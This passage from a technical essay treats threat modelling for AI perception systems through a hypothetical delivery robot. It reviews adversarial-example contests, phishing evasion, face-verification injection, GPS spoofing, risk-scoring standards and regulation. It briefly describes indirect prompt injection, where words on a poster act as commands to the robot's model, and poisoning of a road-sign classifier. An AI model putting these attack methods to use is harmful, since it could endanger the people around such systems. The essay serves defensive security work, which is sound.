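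Four teams fooled every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries, but these counts don't show how much human effort each attack took. The winners, who used the fewest queries, were two scientists from the security firm Kaspersky. They relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work and made their last submission on day 42, the final day. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team probably automated its search, which takes many queries but little human effort. Elapsed time is also an imperfect measure of effort, because the winners spent part of it waiting to see what their rivals did.

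A limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped only the fourth team. It would not have stopped the experts, who had originally planned a method that needed many more queries but dropped it when they saw how few the leader was using.

In a 2022 online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, the head of AI at the security company Sophos said that the main expense lies in building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common for a defender to recognise, rather than in calculating an adversarial example.

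### What each attempt reveals

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, sort what an attacker may know into information about the model, the data, the training method and any defences. Within each category, they rank one piece of information above another if an attacker who has the first can readily work out the second. For a classifier $M$, part of the ranking is

$$\theta \;\longrightarrow\; M(x) \;\longrightarrow\; \arg\max_j M_j(x).$$

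Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $M(x)$ for the scores it gives to each possible label for an input $x$, and the last term for the label with the highest score. An attacker with the parameters can run the model themselves and compute as many scores as they like. The scores are enough to work out the top label, but an attacker who receives only the label can't recover the scores. The framework also includes the number of queries the attacker has left, so a limit on queries is part of the threat model.

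Scores make an attack easier because they reveal partial progress. If a change to a phishing page lowers its score from 0.62 to 0.58, the contestant knows the change helped. A detector that returned only the word "phishing" would give the same answer before and after the change.

Someone watching the delivery robot from the pavement gets even less information than a label would give. They see only whether it stops, and it may have stopped for an unrelated reason, such as a dog. If an attack needed 1,000 trials and the robot passed ten times a day, the attacker would have to spend 100 days in front of its cameras.

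Limited feedback slows attackers down, but it has not protected undefended models. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's comparison of attacks on image classifiers, an attack that used only the model's output labels succeeded 99.5 percent of the time, and one that used its scores succeeded 98.5 percent of the time. Attacks that used the model's parameters succeeded 96 to 100 percent of the time. The attacks can't be ranked by these figures because they changed images in different ways and often targeted different models. The figures also don't show how many more queries an attacker with limited feedback would need.

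Success rates varied much more for transfer attacks, which needed no queries to the target. Three of them averaged between 72 and 93 percent, and a fourth reached 19 percent on the only model with a reported result. Several of the target models already misclassified about a quarter of unaltered images, so part of that success was ordinary error. All of these tests used image files and counted any wrong answer as a success, and nobody had tried the transfer attacks on defended models.

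A company can withhold feedback by design. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner Meta, describe how Facebook handled spam in 2022. The system first checked whether a program was posting automatically, then whether the account was fake or stolen, then whether its activity looked like a normal user's. A classifier examined the picture or text only after these checks, and this is the step targeted in most research papers. An attacker who wanted to send thousands of trial images would first have to get past the automation check.

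A blocked spammer usually couldn't tell which layer was responsible. The same post might lead to a ban one day and a check that the user was human the next, or to no immediate response. Apruzzese and colleagues explain how the layers add to an attacker's work, but they don't show how well the layers worked, because they give no figures for how much spam got through.

### Knocking over the stop sign

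Gilmer and colleagues ask whether an attacker would bother with machine learning. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could spend weeks designing stickers that may not work on the cars' models, or could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Covering the sign or knocking it down takes no knowledge of the model and no trials, and it works in any light and from any angle. Makers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs even without attackers, because signs also blow over in the wind.

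They argue similarly that an impostor at a guarded checkpoint would prefer a good prosthetic mask to the printed eyeglass frames, because the mask might fool the guard as well as the model.

In general, if an easier attack achieves the same goal, blocking the harder one gives little protection. Each of the delivery robot's attackers has an easier option. The prankster can put a crate in the robot's way, the thief can use a crowbar, and the person who wants a collision can push it into the road.

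The argument depends on the goal being the same. Gilmer and colleagues say that a fallen sign would fool the model every time, but a car that has the sign on its map might stop anyway. A fallen sign also endangers every driver at the junction, so somebody will probably report it soon. Stickers that affect only one company's cars might stay up for weeks. An attacker who wants to discredit that company, or to avoid hurting other drivers, may think the extra work is worthwhile. A crowbar is also quick and cheap, but it makes noise and leaves a damaged robot, which raises the thief's chance of being caught.

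### An attacker who is already inside the car

Some experiments give the attacker so much access that an adversarial example is unnecessary. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) assumes that the attacker has already broken into a car's software, knows the model completely and can alter data anywhere between the camera and the motors. The measurements below come from a small research vehicle that follows a road with one camera. Each attack had ten trials, and each trial had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack.

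| Attack | Steering deviation | Extra processing time | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the steering output | 0.72 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Altering camera images with the help of the model's gradients | 0.42 | 3,360% | 68.5% drop |
| Projecting false lane lines onto the road | 0.27 | None | 4.0% |
| Discarding camera frames | Under 0.1 | Moderate | 74.8% drop |

Replacing the output turned the vehicle further, measured on its own steering scale, than altering the images did, and it took almost no computation. An attacker with this access therefore has no reason to alter the images. The comparison is a little unfair to the image attack, because its search started from a random point and could move each pixel value only a tenth of the permitted distance from there. A better search might have turned the vehicle further, but it would still have taken more work than replacing the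 output.

The experiment is more useful for designing a monitor. The attacks left different traces in steering, processing time and frame rate, so a monitor that records all three could help an engineer identify the kind of attack under way. A monitor that checks only the camera images would miss a replaced steering command, because the images stay normal. However, the huge rise in processing time occurred because the image attack ran on the vehicle's own computer. A printed pattern designed on another computer would not leave that trace.

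An attacker outside the car could also use the projected lane lines, since they require no break-in, only a projector and a place to put it. They produced less deviation than the other two steering attacks.

### What phishers did in 2022

To find out what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues examined the July 2022 logs of a commercial phishing detector that uses several image classifiers to analyse screenshots of web pages. They looked at pages imitating the 40 most commonly targeted web domains. The detector processed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of the uncertain inputs until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The others they reviewed were unlike anything in the training data, such as pages with a new logo.

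Most of the 100 pages used simple tricks. The phishers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, left it out on 16, blurred its logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Some pages combined several of these tricks, which phishers have used against text-recognition software for decades. Nothing suggested that anyone had calculated a gradient, although the researchers say they can't rule it out from a screenshot.

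A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. A really good adversarial example would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would not have been in the sample. The logs are therefore good evidence that simple tricks were common and often effective, but weak evidence that sophisticated ones were absent.

### False faces, false positions and traffic cones

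Some of the best records of attacks on a perception component now come from face verification, which banks and other firms use to check customers' identity through a phone or computer camera. In a *presentation attack*, the fraudster holds a mask, a photograph or a screen replaying a video in front of the camera. In an *injection attack*, software feeds false images or video into the system in place of the camera's own. A test that inspects the light reaching the camera can't detect injection, because the false video never passes through the lens.

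A report by the companies Liminal and Unico divides face-fraud cases into 30.9 percent physical presentation, 45.8 percent simple injection and 23.3 percent advanced deepfakes or manipulated monitors, according to Biometric Update's *Global fraud escalation drives new wave of biometric and continuous verification*. About three quarters of cases used the simpler methods. Both companies have an interest in the market for identity checks, and their figures can include only detected fraud.

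Some fraudsters do go to a lot of trouble. In August 2026 Spanish police arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to pose as 30 people in live video checks, to obtain digital certificates that can be used to sign documents. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that he used face-swapping software, forged documents and a lighting rig that imitated their security features. He also had more than 320 phone lines. His equipment and expertise were well above average, but the software failed for a moment and showed the camera his real face.

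People have interfered with satellite positioning on a large scale. A satellite receiver needs no learned model, but its output informs many of the same decisions as machine perception. When the war in Iran began on 28 February 2026, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region in a single day. Some ships appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, attributes the count, which covers both jamming and spoofing, to the shipping intelligence firm Windward.

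*How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites a researcher's estimate that interference affects about 900 flights a day. Interference can set off a false warning to pull up when the plane is flying at a safe height. It also contributed to the loss of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight on 25 December 2024 by preventing the crew from landing at Grozny as planned. At least 38 of the 67 people on board died. Interference was not the main cause, since Russia's president later said that Russian air-defence missiles were responsible.

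Most of these ships and aircraft were not the intended targets. Armed forces broadcast the signals to divert drones and missiles, but the signals also affect anyone else in range. A threat model that lists only people with a motive to attack the delivery robot would omit these forces, which don't know the robot exists. A vehicle's owner can also be the attacker. According to a Royal Institute of Navigation report cited by Hunt, some ships falsify their positions to evade sanctions or fish in protected waters. Pirates have also misdirected cargo ships to places where they could rob them, much as the thief would like to do with the robot.

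Other attackers just use objects. Ukraine's army put out wooden replicas of American rocket launchers in 2022, and Russia fired cruise missiles at some of them. Those decoys had to fool people watching drone video, and a model trained on similar video might well make the same mistake. In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco found they could immobilise driverless taxis by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. The attack didn't depend on false perception, since there really was a cone in front of the sensors.

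### Why incident databases miss most attacks

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm and failures involving AI. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched it in August 2022, it held more than 1,600 reports. They got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

Those numbers are far too low to measure how often people attack perception systems. Between January and August 2025, the security firm Group-IB recorded 8,065 attempts to get AI-generated faces past one financial institution's checks, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*. That is about five times the number of reports the database held on all kinds of AI failure. A public database might list all 8,065 attempts as one incident or have no record of them.

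Such collections can miss attacks for several reasons. A successful attack may look like an accident, such as a robot stopping for no obvious reason. The victim may not notice the attack, and a company that does notice has little reason to publicise it. Reporters and police use their own categories, so a search for "adversarial" won't find a forged selfie filed under fraud. The database has grown since 2022, but growth doesn't solve these problems.

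Even where authorities collect reports routinely, counts can differ widely. The International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events in the 21 months to September 2024, while a separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in one month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. Both figures could be right, since one counts events and the other counts flights, but each alone gives a very different idea of the problem.

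### The case for assuming the worst

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they argue that companies have limited budgets and should deal with likely attacks first. Others in security prefer, with good reason, to plan for the strongest plausible attacker.

Attackers use simple tricks because they work. When a company blocks the easiest attack, attackers move to the next easiest, so the attacks recorded today partly reflect the defences in place. In face fraud, for example, providers of online age checks now routinely test whether a live person is in front of the camera, and Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a threat to age assurance* describes injection as a way around that test. A designer who studied only masks and photographs would not have prepared for injection.

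The cost of developing a method also stops protecting a system once someone shares the method. In the parcel example, the thief needed 40 attempts to recover £1,000 of work. If somebody else sold the method for £20, the thief would expect to profit from the first attempt. Such a market already exists for fake faces. Biometric Update reports that developers charge between $10 and $50 for deepfake images and up to $15 for a ready-made synthetic identity. Some companies rent face-swapping software to criminals for $1,000 to $10,000. The buyers don't need to understand the model they are deceiving, because the sellers have developed the method for them.

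States can pay for methods that no thief could afford, and they rarely fear arrest. The interference around Iran and Ukraine shows that they will attack sensors when they have a reason to. Most documented cases so far involve powerful transmitters, which suggests that states, too, prefer simple methods when these are good enough. That preference might change as more drones navigate by camera instead of by satellite.

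AI tools may reduce the skill an attack requires. The chief executive of Yoti, which sells age checks, said at a 2026 industry summit that it was now easier than ever for a digitally literate teenager to work out a simple injection attack, Biometric Update reports. Interpol's 2026 report on Africa found that AI played a part in 55 percent of reported cybercrimes there in 2025. Interpol also says that identity thieves moved that year from stealing passwords towards synthetic identities and AI that can bypass biometric checks, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification*. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, also describes manipulated "selfie injections", IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* reports.

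This evidence is fairly strong for face fraud, even though much of it comes from companies that sell defences. It doesn't show that attacking a robot in the street also takes less skill than it used to. Generating a face takes only software, but hiding a van from a lidar still requires someone to aim a device at it. Signs that contain instructions are probably the closest to an exception. Software did most of the design work for the CHAI signs, so an attacker with access to the target model would have needed little expertise.

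How much weight the company should give the worst case depends partly on how quickly it could respond. If thieves start telephoning the control room, the company can change its telephone procedure within a day. If it has bought a thousand lidars and someone begins selling a device that blinds them, replacing the sensors could take years. So it would make sense to fix the telephone procedure first, because that attack is easy and likely, but to choose the next lidar on the assumption that a device that blinds it will be on sale before it wears out.

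## How is a threat model written down and ranked?

The delivery robot's company can decide without a formal method to fix its telephone procedure before replacing its lidars. But once its list has forty threats, and a regulator or insurer may ask why one came before another, the company needs a written record and a consistent way of ranking. Some published frameworks prompt analysts to think of threats, and others supply shared names for attacks. Vehicle makers use a points system that gives each threat a risk value from 1 to 5. Most of these frameworks grew out of computer security, where an attacker usually has to break into a system, so they need adjusting for an attacker who only has to put up a poster.

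### STRIDE and the attacks it tends to miss

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, is a list of six kinds of threat. An analyst takes each part of a data-flow diagram and asks which of the six could happen there.

| Kind of threat | Meaning | Case for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | A caller claims to be the customer |
| Tampering | Altering data or code | Someone edits the stored map |
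| Repudiation | Denying an action that no record proves | A customer denies receiving a parcel |
| Information disclosure | Revealing private data | Street recordings leak |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | The prankster keeps the robot stationary |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | Words on a poster act as commands |

A picture of a stop sign on a billboard is hard to classify under STRIDE. It could count as spoofing, because the picture imitates a real sign, or as tampering, because it changes what the camera records. But STRIDE focuses on accounts, messages and stored data, and the person who put up the picture hasn't interfered with any of those.

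Adam Shostack, who wrote a well-known book on threat modelling, makes a similar criticism in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). He would not generally expect a STRIDE analysis to uncover perturbation attacks unless the analysts had special training. He also questions a Microsoft example in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image and supposedly needs no special privileges. When Shostack sketched the system, he saw that the attacker would need permission to write to the clinic's image store to put the altered file back. He recommends drawing the system and marking where the attacker is. For the delivery robot, the same exercise shows that the attacker needs no such permission, because a poster is already in front of the camera.

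Several researchers have adapted STRIDE to machine learning. *STRIDE-AI* starts from the assets of a learned system and is meant for security practitioners who are not AI experts. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* argues that earlier adaptations lack a proper model of the system and don't reconcile attacks on models with conventional attacks. For a perception component, it would help to list the description of the scene as a separate asset, with the requirement that it match the actual street. An analyst who asks how someone could tamper with that asset will fairly quickly think of attacks that use posters or lasers.

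### Microsoft's guidance for AI systems

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's supplement to its usual practice, lists eleven threats specific to machine learning. It gives each a severity and compares it to an older kind of attack. It treats perturbation as a breach of the integrity of the model's input. A separate entry, rated critical, covers adversarial examples in the physical world, such as coloured light that stops a car from recognising a stop sign.

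Their review questions are probably more useful than the ratings. One is how the developers would know if the model's outputs were wrong but caused no reported errors, which is what happens when the robot misses a van. Shostack complains that such questions suggest a review just before launch. He would ask them in the future tense, while the design can still change.

The guidance assigns severities to types of attack, which doesn't suit perception well. It rates targeted misclassification as critical and confidence reduction one level lower, as important. But in the first section's example, mistaking a van for a lorry doesn't change what the robot does, while lowering its confidence can make it stop, which is what a thief wants. A severity is more informative when the analyst assigns it to a decision.

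Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns against ranking threats by impact multiplied by likelihood, because behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service. It recommends setting priority by impact and using likelihood to choose the response, so that rare but severe failures might go to a person for review while frequent ones need automatic controls. The argument from scale is weaker for a company whose robots make a thousand crossings a day, which would see such behaviour about once in three years. The recommendation still makes sense for the robots because an attacker can make a rare event happen on purpose.

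Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI* also advises developers to treat all external inputs as untrusted. In a chatbot, this rule separates a stranger's document from the developer's instructions. But everything the delivery robot's cameras record is external input, so the analyst still has to write down how much of each input an attacker can control.

### Two catalogues of attacks

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques intruders use, grouped by what each technique helps them achieve. According to Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021), Microsoft and MITRE released a similar catalogue for attacks on machine learning, with case studies of attacks on production systems, which evolved into MITRE ATLAS. This grouping encourages a designer to consider steps an attacker takes before approaching the robot, such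 as obtaining a similar model to practise on. A case study shows that an attack has worked somewhere, but not how often anyone attempts it.

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, from 2025, defines terms for attacks and classifies them by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It separates predictive AI, which classifies or estimates, from generative AI, which produces text or images. The delivery robot contains both kinds, so a poster that shows a stop sign is an evasion attack on the detector, while the same poster with an order written on it is an indirect prompt injection against the model that reads notices. Two companies that use NIST's terms can compare their threat lists, but the taxonomy doesn't include a way to score threats.

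General catalogues of this kind can be coarse when applied to perception. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) defines eleven kinds of access that an attacker may have. Ten concern the pipeline, the model, its outputs or various datasets. The eleventh, sensor data access, would have to cover stickers, lasers, mirrors and tape, although these give an attacker very different amounts of control.

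### How vehicle makers rate a threat

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, includes a method called *threat analysis and risk assessment* (TARA). A person who wants to hide an approaching van from the delivery robot can serve as an example, although the standard doesn't cover such robots.

The analyst begins with a *damage scenario*, which describes the harm but not how it came about. For example, the robot crosses in front of a van, and the driver swerves into a pedestrian. The analyst rates its *impact* on safety, finance, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. A *threat scenario* then states which property of which asset fails, in this case the integrity of the robot's list of vehicles. An *attack path* is a sequence of steps leading to that failure, such as learning how the sensors work, building a device and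 aiming it from the kerb.

The last input is *feasibility*, which measures how easily someone could follow the path. The standard leaves the method open but gives three examples. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the values for the most detailed one, which adds up points for what the attack requires:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
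| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. An example matrix in the standard then gives the risk value:

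| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that hiding the van requires several experts (8 points), up to six months (17), restricted information about the sensors (3), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and bespoke equipment (7). The total is 39, so feasibility is very low. Combined with the severe impact, this gives a risk value of 2.

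Most threats have several possible paths. As *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) explains, the threat takes the rating of its most feasible path. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) rates each path by its hardest step. Together, the two rules give

$$F(t) = \max_{P} \; \min_{s \in P} F(s),$$

where $F$ is feasibility, $P$ is a path that leads to threat $t$, and $s$ is a step on that path.

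### Where perception attacks fit badly

A threat scenario in this method needs an asset whose security somebody violates. When the prankster puts up a false notice, the camera records it accurately, every message inside the robot is authentic and every program runs as intended, so an analyst won't find a breached component. The entry becomes easier to write if the asset is the truth of a statement the planner relies on, such as "no vehicle will arrive within eight seconds".

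The standard's other two example methods give every physical attack the lowest rating, however weak the system's protection. One is based only on how the attacker reaches the target. It rates an attack over a network as high, from an adjacent network as medium, by local access as low and by physical access as very low. The other borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores software flaws. Breier and Hou show that its formula gives a physical attack at most 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low.

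Breier and Hou wrote about attacks on vehicle electronics, such as reading keys out of a chip, but perception has the same problem. A laser attack from across the road is physical in the everyday sense, even though the attacker never touches the robot. An analyst who enters "physical" has rated the attack's feasibility very low before considering whether the laser works.

The points method avoids this problem, but its result depends heavily on who the analyst assumes the attacker is. Breier and Hou rate a hardware attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip skip a security check. The attack scores 27, or very low, for the first person to work it out, who needs months. It scores 11, or high, for someone who follows the published procedure on their own vehicle. Following the same procedure scores 15 in a repair workshop and 21 for a stranger who must remove a part and replace it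 unnoticed, so one attack can receive any of the four ratings.

The standard's scale has one entry for window of opportunity, which covers both the time to prepare an attack and the time to carry it out. This makes the rating especially ambiguous for a robot in the street. An attacker who buys a lidar of the same type can practise on it without limit, but may have only two seconds to attack the robot.

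A single total also hides a judgement about how to compare unlike quantities. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, corrupted half the training images of a small model that reads German road signs, and its accuracy fell from 94 to 6 percent. They recorded the attacker's effort as 21 steps, 1,037 seconds and a certain load on the computer, and found no sound way to combine these into one value. The steps are tasks such as choosing a trigger and training a model, so the figures also give little information about how an attacker would gain access to half of somebody's training images. ISO/SAE 21434 simply assigns points to each quantity, so that taking six months instead of one adds 13 points and needing several experts instead of a layman adds 8.

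The scale doesn't measure how often an attack works. Suppose a thief has to deceive the robot about its position, the doorway and the keypad code, and each trick works half the time, independently of the others. All three work only one time in eight, but the hardest-step rule gives the whole path the same rating as its hardest trick. This matters less for the flaws the method was designed for, because someone who extracts a password can normally use it every time.

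### Faults, limitations and attacks

Other vehicle standards deal with unintended perception errors. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a function's own limitations when nothing is broken, and *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of an object detector that misclassifies an object. Engineers call the second field *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. SOTIF analysis sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them, so that testing can uncover the unknown unsafe ones, which an attacker also looks for.

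Standards can fail to cover deliberate attacks on sensors. In *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021) note that ISO 21448 left security out of scope, while ISO/SAE 21434 addressed security in general but not particular threats such as sensor attacks. They used early versions of both, and ISO 21448 has since become a full standard.

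To bridge the gap, they applied a safety method to a car with automatic emergency braking. They began with rules the car must obey, such as braking within a set time when an object is within a set distance. Next they listed ways the braking system could break those rules, then matched published attacks on radar, cameras and lidar to the causes of those violations. This produced 102 attack scenarios for one function, each tied to a harmful action from the start.

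They then simulated some of these. With a jammer 30 metres away and only radar in use, the car detected a pedestrian too late and hit them. When the software also used the camera, the car stopped in time, but the simulated attacker had not attacked the camera. Another test varied how many detections the tracker needed before it confirmed an object. Requiring nine out of twelve led to more crashes under jamming than requiring two out of two, but with the quicker two-out-of-two setting the car sometimes braked too early. A security team that looked only at the jamming results would choose two out of two, which makes the car more prone to unnecessary stops.

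ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in vehicles. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive an AI system's safety requirements from several sources, including a definition of the inputs it must handle and the shortcomings that appear in operation. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) used only ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 to assess a battery estimator, but notes that systems with complex sensors also need ISO 21448. This would apply to any perception component.

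According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions. Attacks make setting those rates even harder, because an error rate measured on ordinary roads doesn't apply when someone is choosing the errors.

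### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. A non-binding summary on the European Commission's page *Article 15* lists adversarial examples and the poisoning of data and models among the attacks that security measures should prevent. The Act itself requires measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks "where appropriate". It sets no maximum success rate for an attack, so a company's own threat model is likely to be its main evidence of what was appropriate.

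The summary lists resilience to errors and faults separately from cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes changes in a model's output caused by an adversary from those with natural causes, such as a shift in the data. A company has to address both.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as identifying people remotely by their faces or controlling road traffic. The later date is for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

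Article 15 also covers only part of machine perception. The list of high-risk uses excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as the face checks in the previous section. The Act leaves cars and other type-approved vehicles mainly to vehicle law, and the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

The main cybersecurity regulation for vehicles is UN Regulation 155, which the EU published in its current form as *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). Breier and Hou explain that a manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment for the vehicle to get approval to sell a vehicle type. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a British government page, says the requirements correspond closely to ISO/SAE 21434. The regulation covers cars, goods vehicles,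 trailers with at least one electronic control unit, and certain quadricycles that can drive themselves.

A pavement robot is in none of these categories. It would probably count as machinery in the EU, and the company would need legal advice on how the amended AI Act treats machinery. The company could still use the car industry's method, since it is public and customers or insurers may recognise it.

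### When an attack pays

Breier and Hou propose a test for deciding which attacks to ignore. An attack path $P'$ *dominates* another path $P$ if it can cause at least as much damage and needs no more of any of the five factors. The designer should then deal with $P'$ first. This test formalises the earlier point about knocking over a stop sign. Of the ten published attacks on vehicle electronics that Breier and Hou reviewed, seven used a mechanism such as a debugging or update interface, and only four attacked a cryptographic computation.

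By this test, pushing the robot into the road dominates using a laser to hide a van from it, because pushing takes no time, skill, knowledge or equipment. No security control can remove that option, so the designer might strike the laser off the list. That would overlook the attacker's risk of being caught, since a person pushing the robot is in front of its cameras, while one using a laser may never come under suspicion. The points scale accounts for this only partly. It rates the window of opportunity as harder when an attack must go unnoticed, but it doesn't score the consequences for an attacker who gets caught.

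The parcel calculation from the previous section includes that risk. In a shorter form, an attack pays when

$$pG > C + qL,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are again the chances of success and of being caught, $G$ is the gain, $L$ is the penalty, and $C$ is the cost of an attempt, including a share of the development cost.

Suppose a thief has two ways to steal a £100 parcel, with invented numbers for each. A phone call to the control room works one time in ten, costs £1 and carries a 0.5 percent chance of a £1,000 penalty. The expected gain is £10 and the expected cost, including the penalty, is £6, so the call pays. Deceiving the robot about its position and doorway works three times in ten, costs £40 and carries a 5 percent chance of the same penalty. The expected gain is £30 and the expected cost is £90, so it doesn't pay. If the company starts delivering £1,000 phones, the expected gain from deceiving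 the robot rises to £300 and both methods pay, even though the sensors are no easier to deceive and their feasibility rating hasn't changed.

The calculation describes a professional thief reasonably well, but it leaves out many other attackers. Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, list revenge, outrage and fame among attackers' motives, alongside money and sabotage. The prankster gains a funny video, which has no obvious price. Someone with a grudge who wants a collision may not care about $L$. The calculation also doesn't fit the states in the previous section, which rarely fear arrest and often disturb systems they never meant to attack. Even thieves act on their own guesses about $p$ and $q$, and an overconfident one will attempt an attack that doesn't pay. It seems sensible to use the calculation for theft and to assume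 that somebody will eventually be willing to carry out the other threats.

### The robot's threat model

The table below uses the standard's points and matrix, but every rating in it is invented. Severe means someone could die or be seriously injured, major means disruption across the fleet, and moderate means a lost parcel or a stranded robot. The five numbers are for time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment, in that order.

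| Attacker | Channel | Control | Decision | Impact | Feasibility | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster | Text on a notice | Chooses the words | Reroute, stop | Moderate | 0+0+0+1+0 = 1, high | 3 |
| Prankster | Scene, then reports shared between robots | One false obstacle, repeated to the fleet | Reroute | Major | 1+3+3+1+0 = 8, high | 4 |
| Thief | Remote operator, by telephone | Complete if the operator believes the story | Unlock | Moderate | 0+3+3+1+0 = 7, high | 3 |
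| Thief | Satellite signals, doorway and keypad | Partial, and all three checks must pass | Unlock | Moderate | 4+6+3+4+4 = 21, low | 2 |
| Person who wants a collision | Light reaching the lidar and cameras | Partial, and the van must vanish from both | Cross | Severe | 17+8+3+4+7 = 39, very low | 2 |
| Person who wants a collision | Tape on a sensor | One fixed distortion, with no choice of moment | Cross | Severe | 4+6+0+1+4 = 15, medium | 4 |
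| Person who wants a collision | Recordings that return to training | Slight, since they can only stage scenes | Cross, after an update | Severe | 19+6+7+1+0 = 33, very low | 2 |

The telephone call dominates the other theft because it leads to the same loss and scores no higher on any factor. Stricter telephone checks would change that, and the company would then have to reassess the other theft.

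The control column doesn't affect the priorities, because the standard's method doesn't use it. Tape on a sensor ranks level with a false obstacle that disrupts the whole fleet, even though most days with the tape in place would probably pass without a collision. The company might reasonably lower the tape entry, provided it writes down why. Microsoft's newer guidance would instead raise all three collision threats to the top because of their impact, including two that the matrix puts at the bottom.

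A threat's rank can depend heavily on one assumption. The hidden van's score of 39 is based on an attacker who has to invent the attack. If somebody started selling a device that does the job, a buyer would need some skill (3), less than a day (0), no inside information (0), the same moderate opportunity (4) and equipment that is now only specialised (4). The total would fall to 11 and feasibility would become high. The priority would rise from 2 to 5, moving the threat from joint last place to first even though the robot had not changed.

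Breier and Hou would not wait for the device to go on sale. In their method, a rating of very low means that the hardware resists the attack, and the analyst needs evidence of that resistance to give the rating. Until then, the analyst has to score the attack as if someone were following a known procedure. If the company applied the same rule to its sensors, the hidden van would have a priority of 5 today, and only test results could lower it.

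## What protects a decision when its inputs cannot be trusted?

The delivery robot's company can't stop people from changing the street, so its defences have to work with inputs that may be false. In the previous section's terms, an attack is worth attempting when $pG > C + qL$. Inputs that are hard to falsify raise $C$, the cost of an attempt. Cross-checks and more robust models lower $p$, the chance that it works. Limits on what the robot may do based on its model's output alone reduce $G$, the attacker's gain from deceiving it.

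### Inputs that cost more to falsify

Evtimov and colleagues recommend *robust input modalities*, which are kinds of input that are hard to falsify. Someone who can send pixels straight to a model can replace the whole picture at will. Someone who has to fool a camera must project an image or make an object, and an object that also deceives a depth sensor is harder to make. These obstacles make an attack more difficult without preventing it, and projecting a phantom image is still fairly easy.

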